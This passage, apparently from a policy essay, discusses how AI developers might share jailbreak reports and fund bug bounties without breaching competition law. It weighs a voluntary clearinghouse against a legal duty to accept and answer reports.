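**Competition law** could make developers cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's director told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Exchanging jailbreaks to improve safety seems easy to defend. A joint bounty fund may be riskier, because rivals would jointly decide how much to pay the testers who supply them. In the example, four developers that would have paid 12 separately could agree to pay 3 in total. An independent body that set awards by severity, without letting developers agree on a price, would reduce the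 legal risk and the harm to testers.

A voluntary clearinghouse could start with the developers that already share information through the Frontier Model Forum. If it published who had joined and how quickly each member fixed its flaws, customers could see this, which might put pressure on other developers to join. But the published figures could also make a careful developer that invites many reports look worse than one that stays out, unless the clearinghouse tested non-members too.

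If a developer with poor safeguards never joins, people who want help with an attack can keep using its model. A law could require every large developer to accept reports from the clearinghouse, answer them by a deadline and help fund the clearinghouse, without requiring the developer to share anything of its own. That would address free riding more directly than asking for volunteers. It would do less for models people have already downloaded, since a report could improve only the next version.
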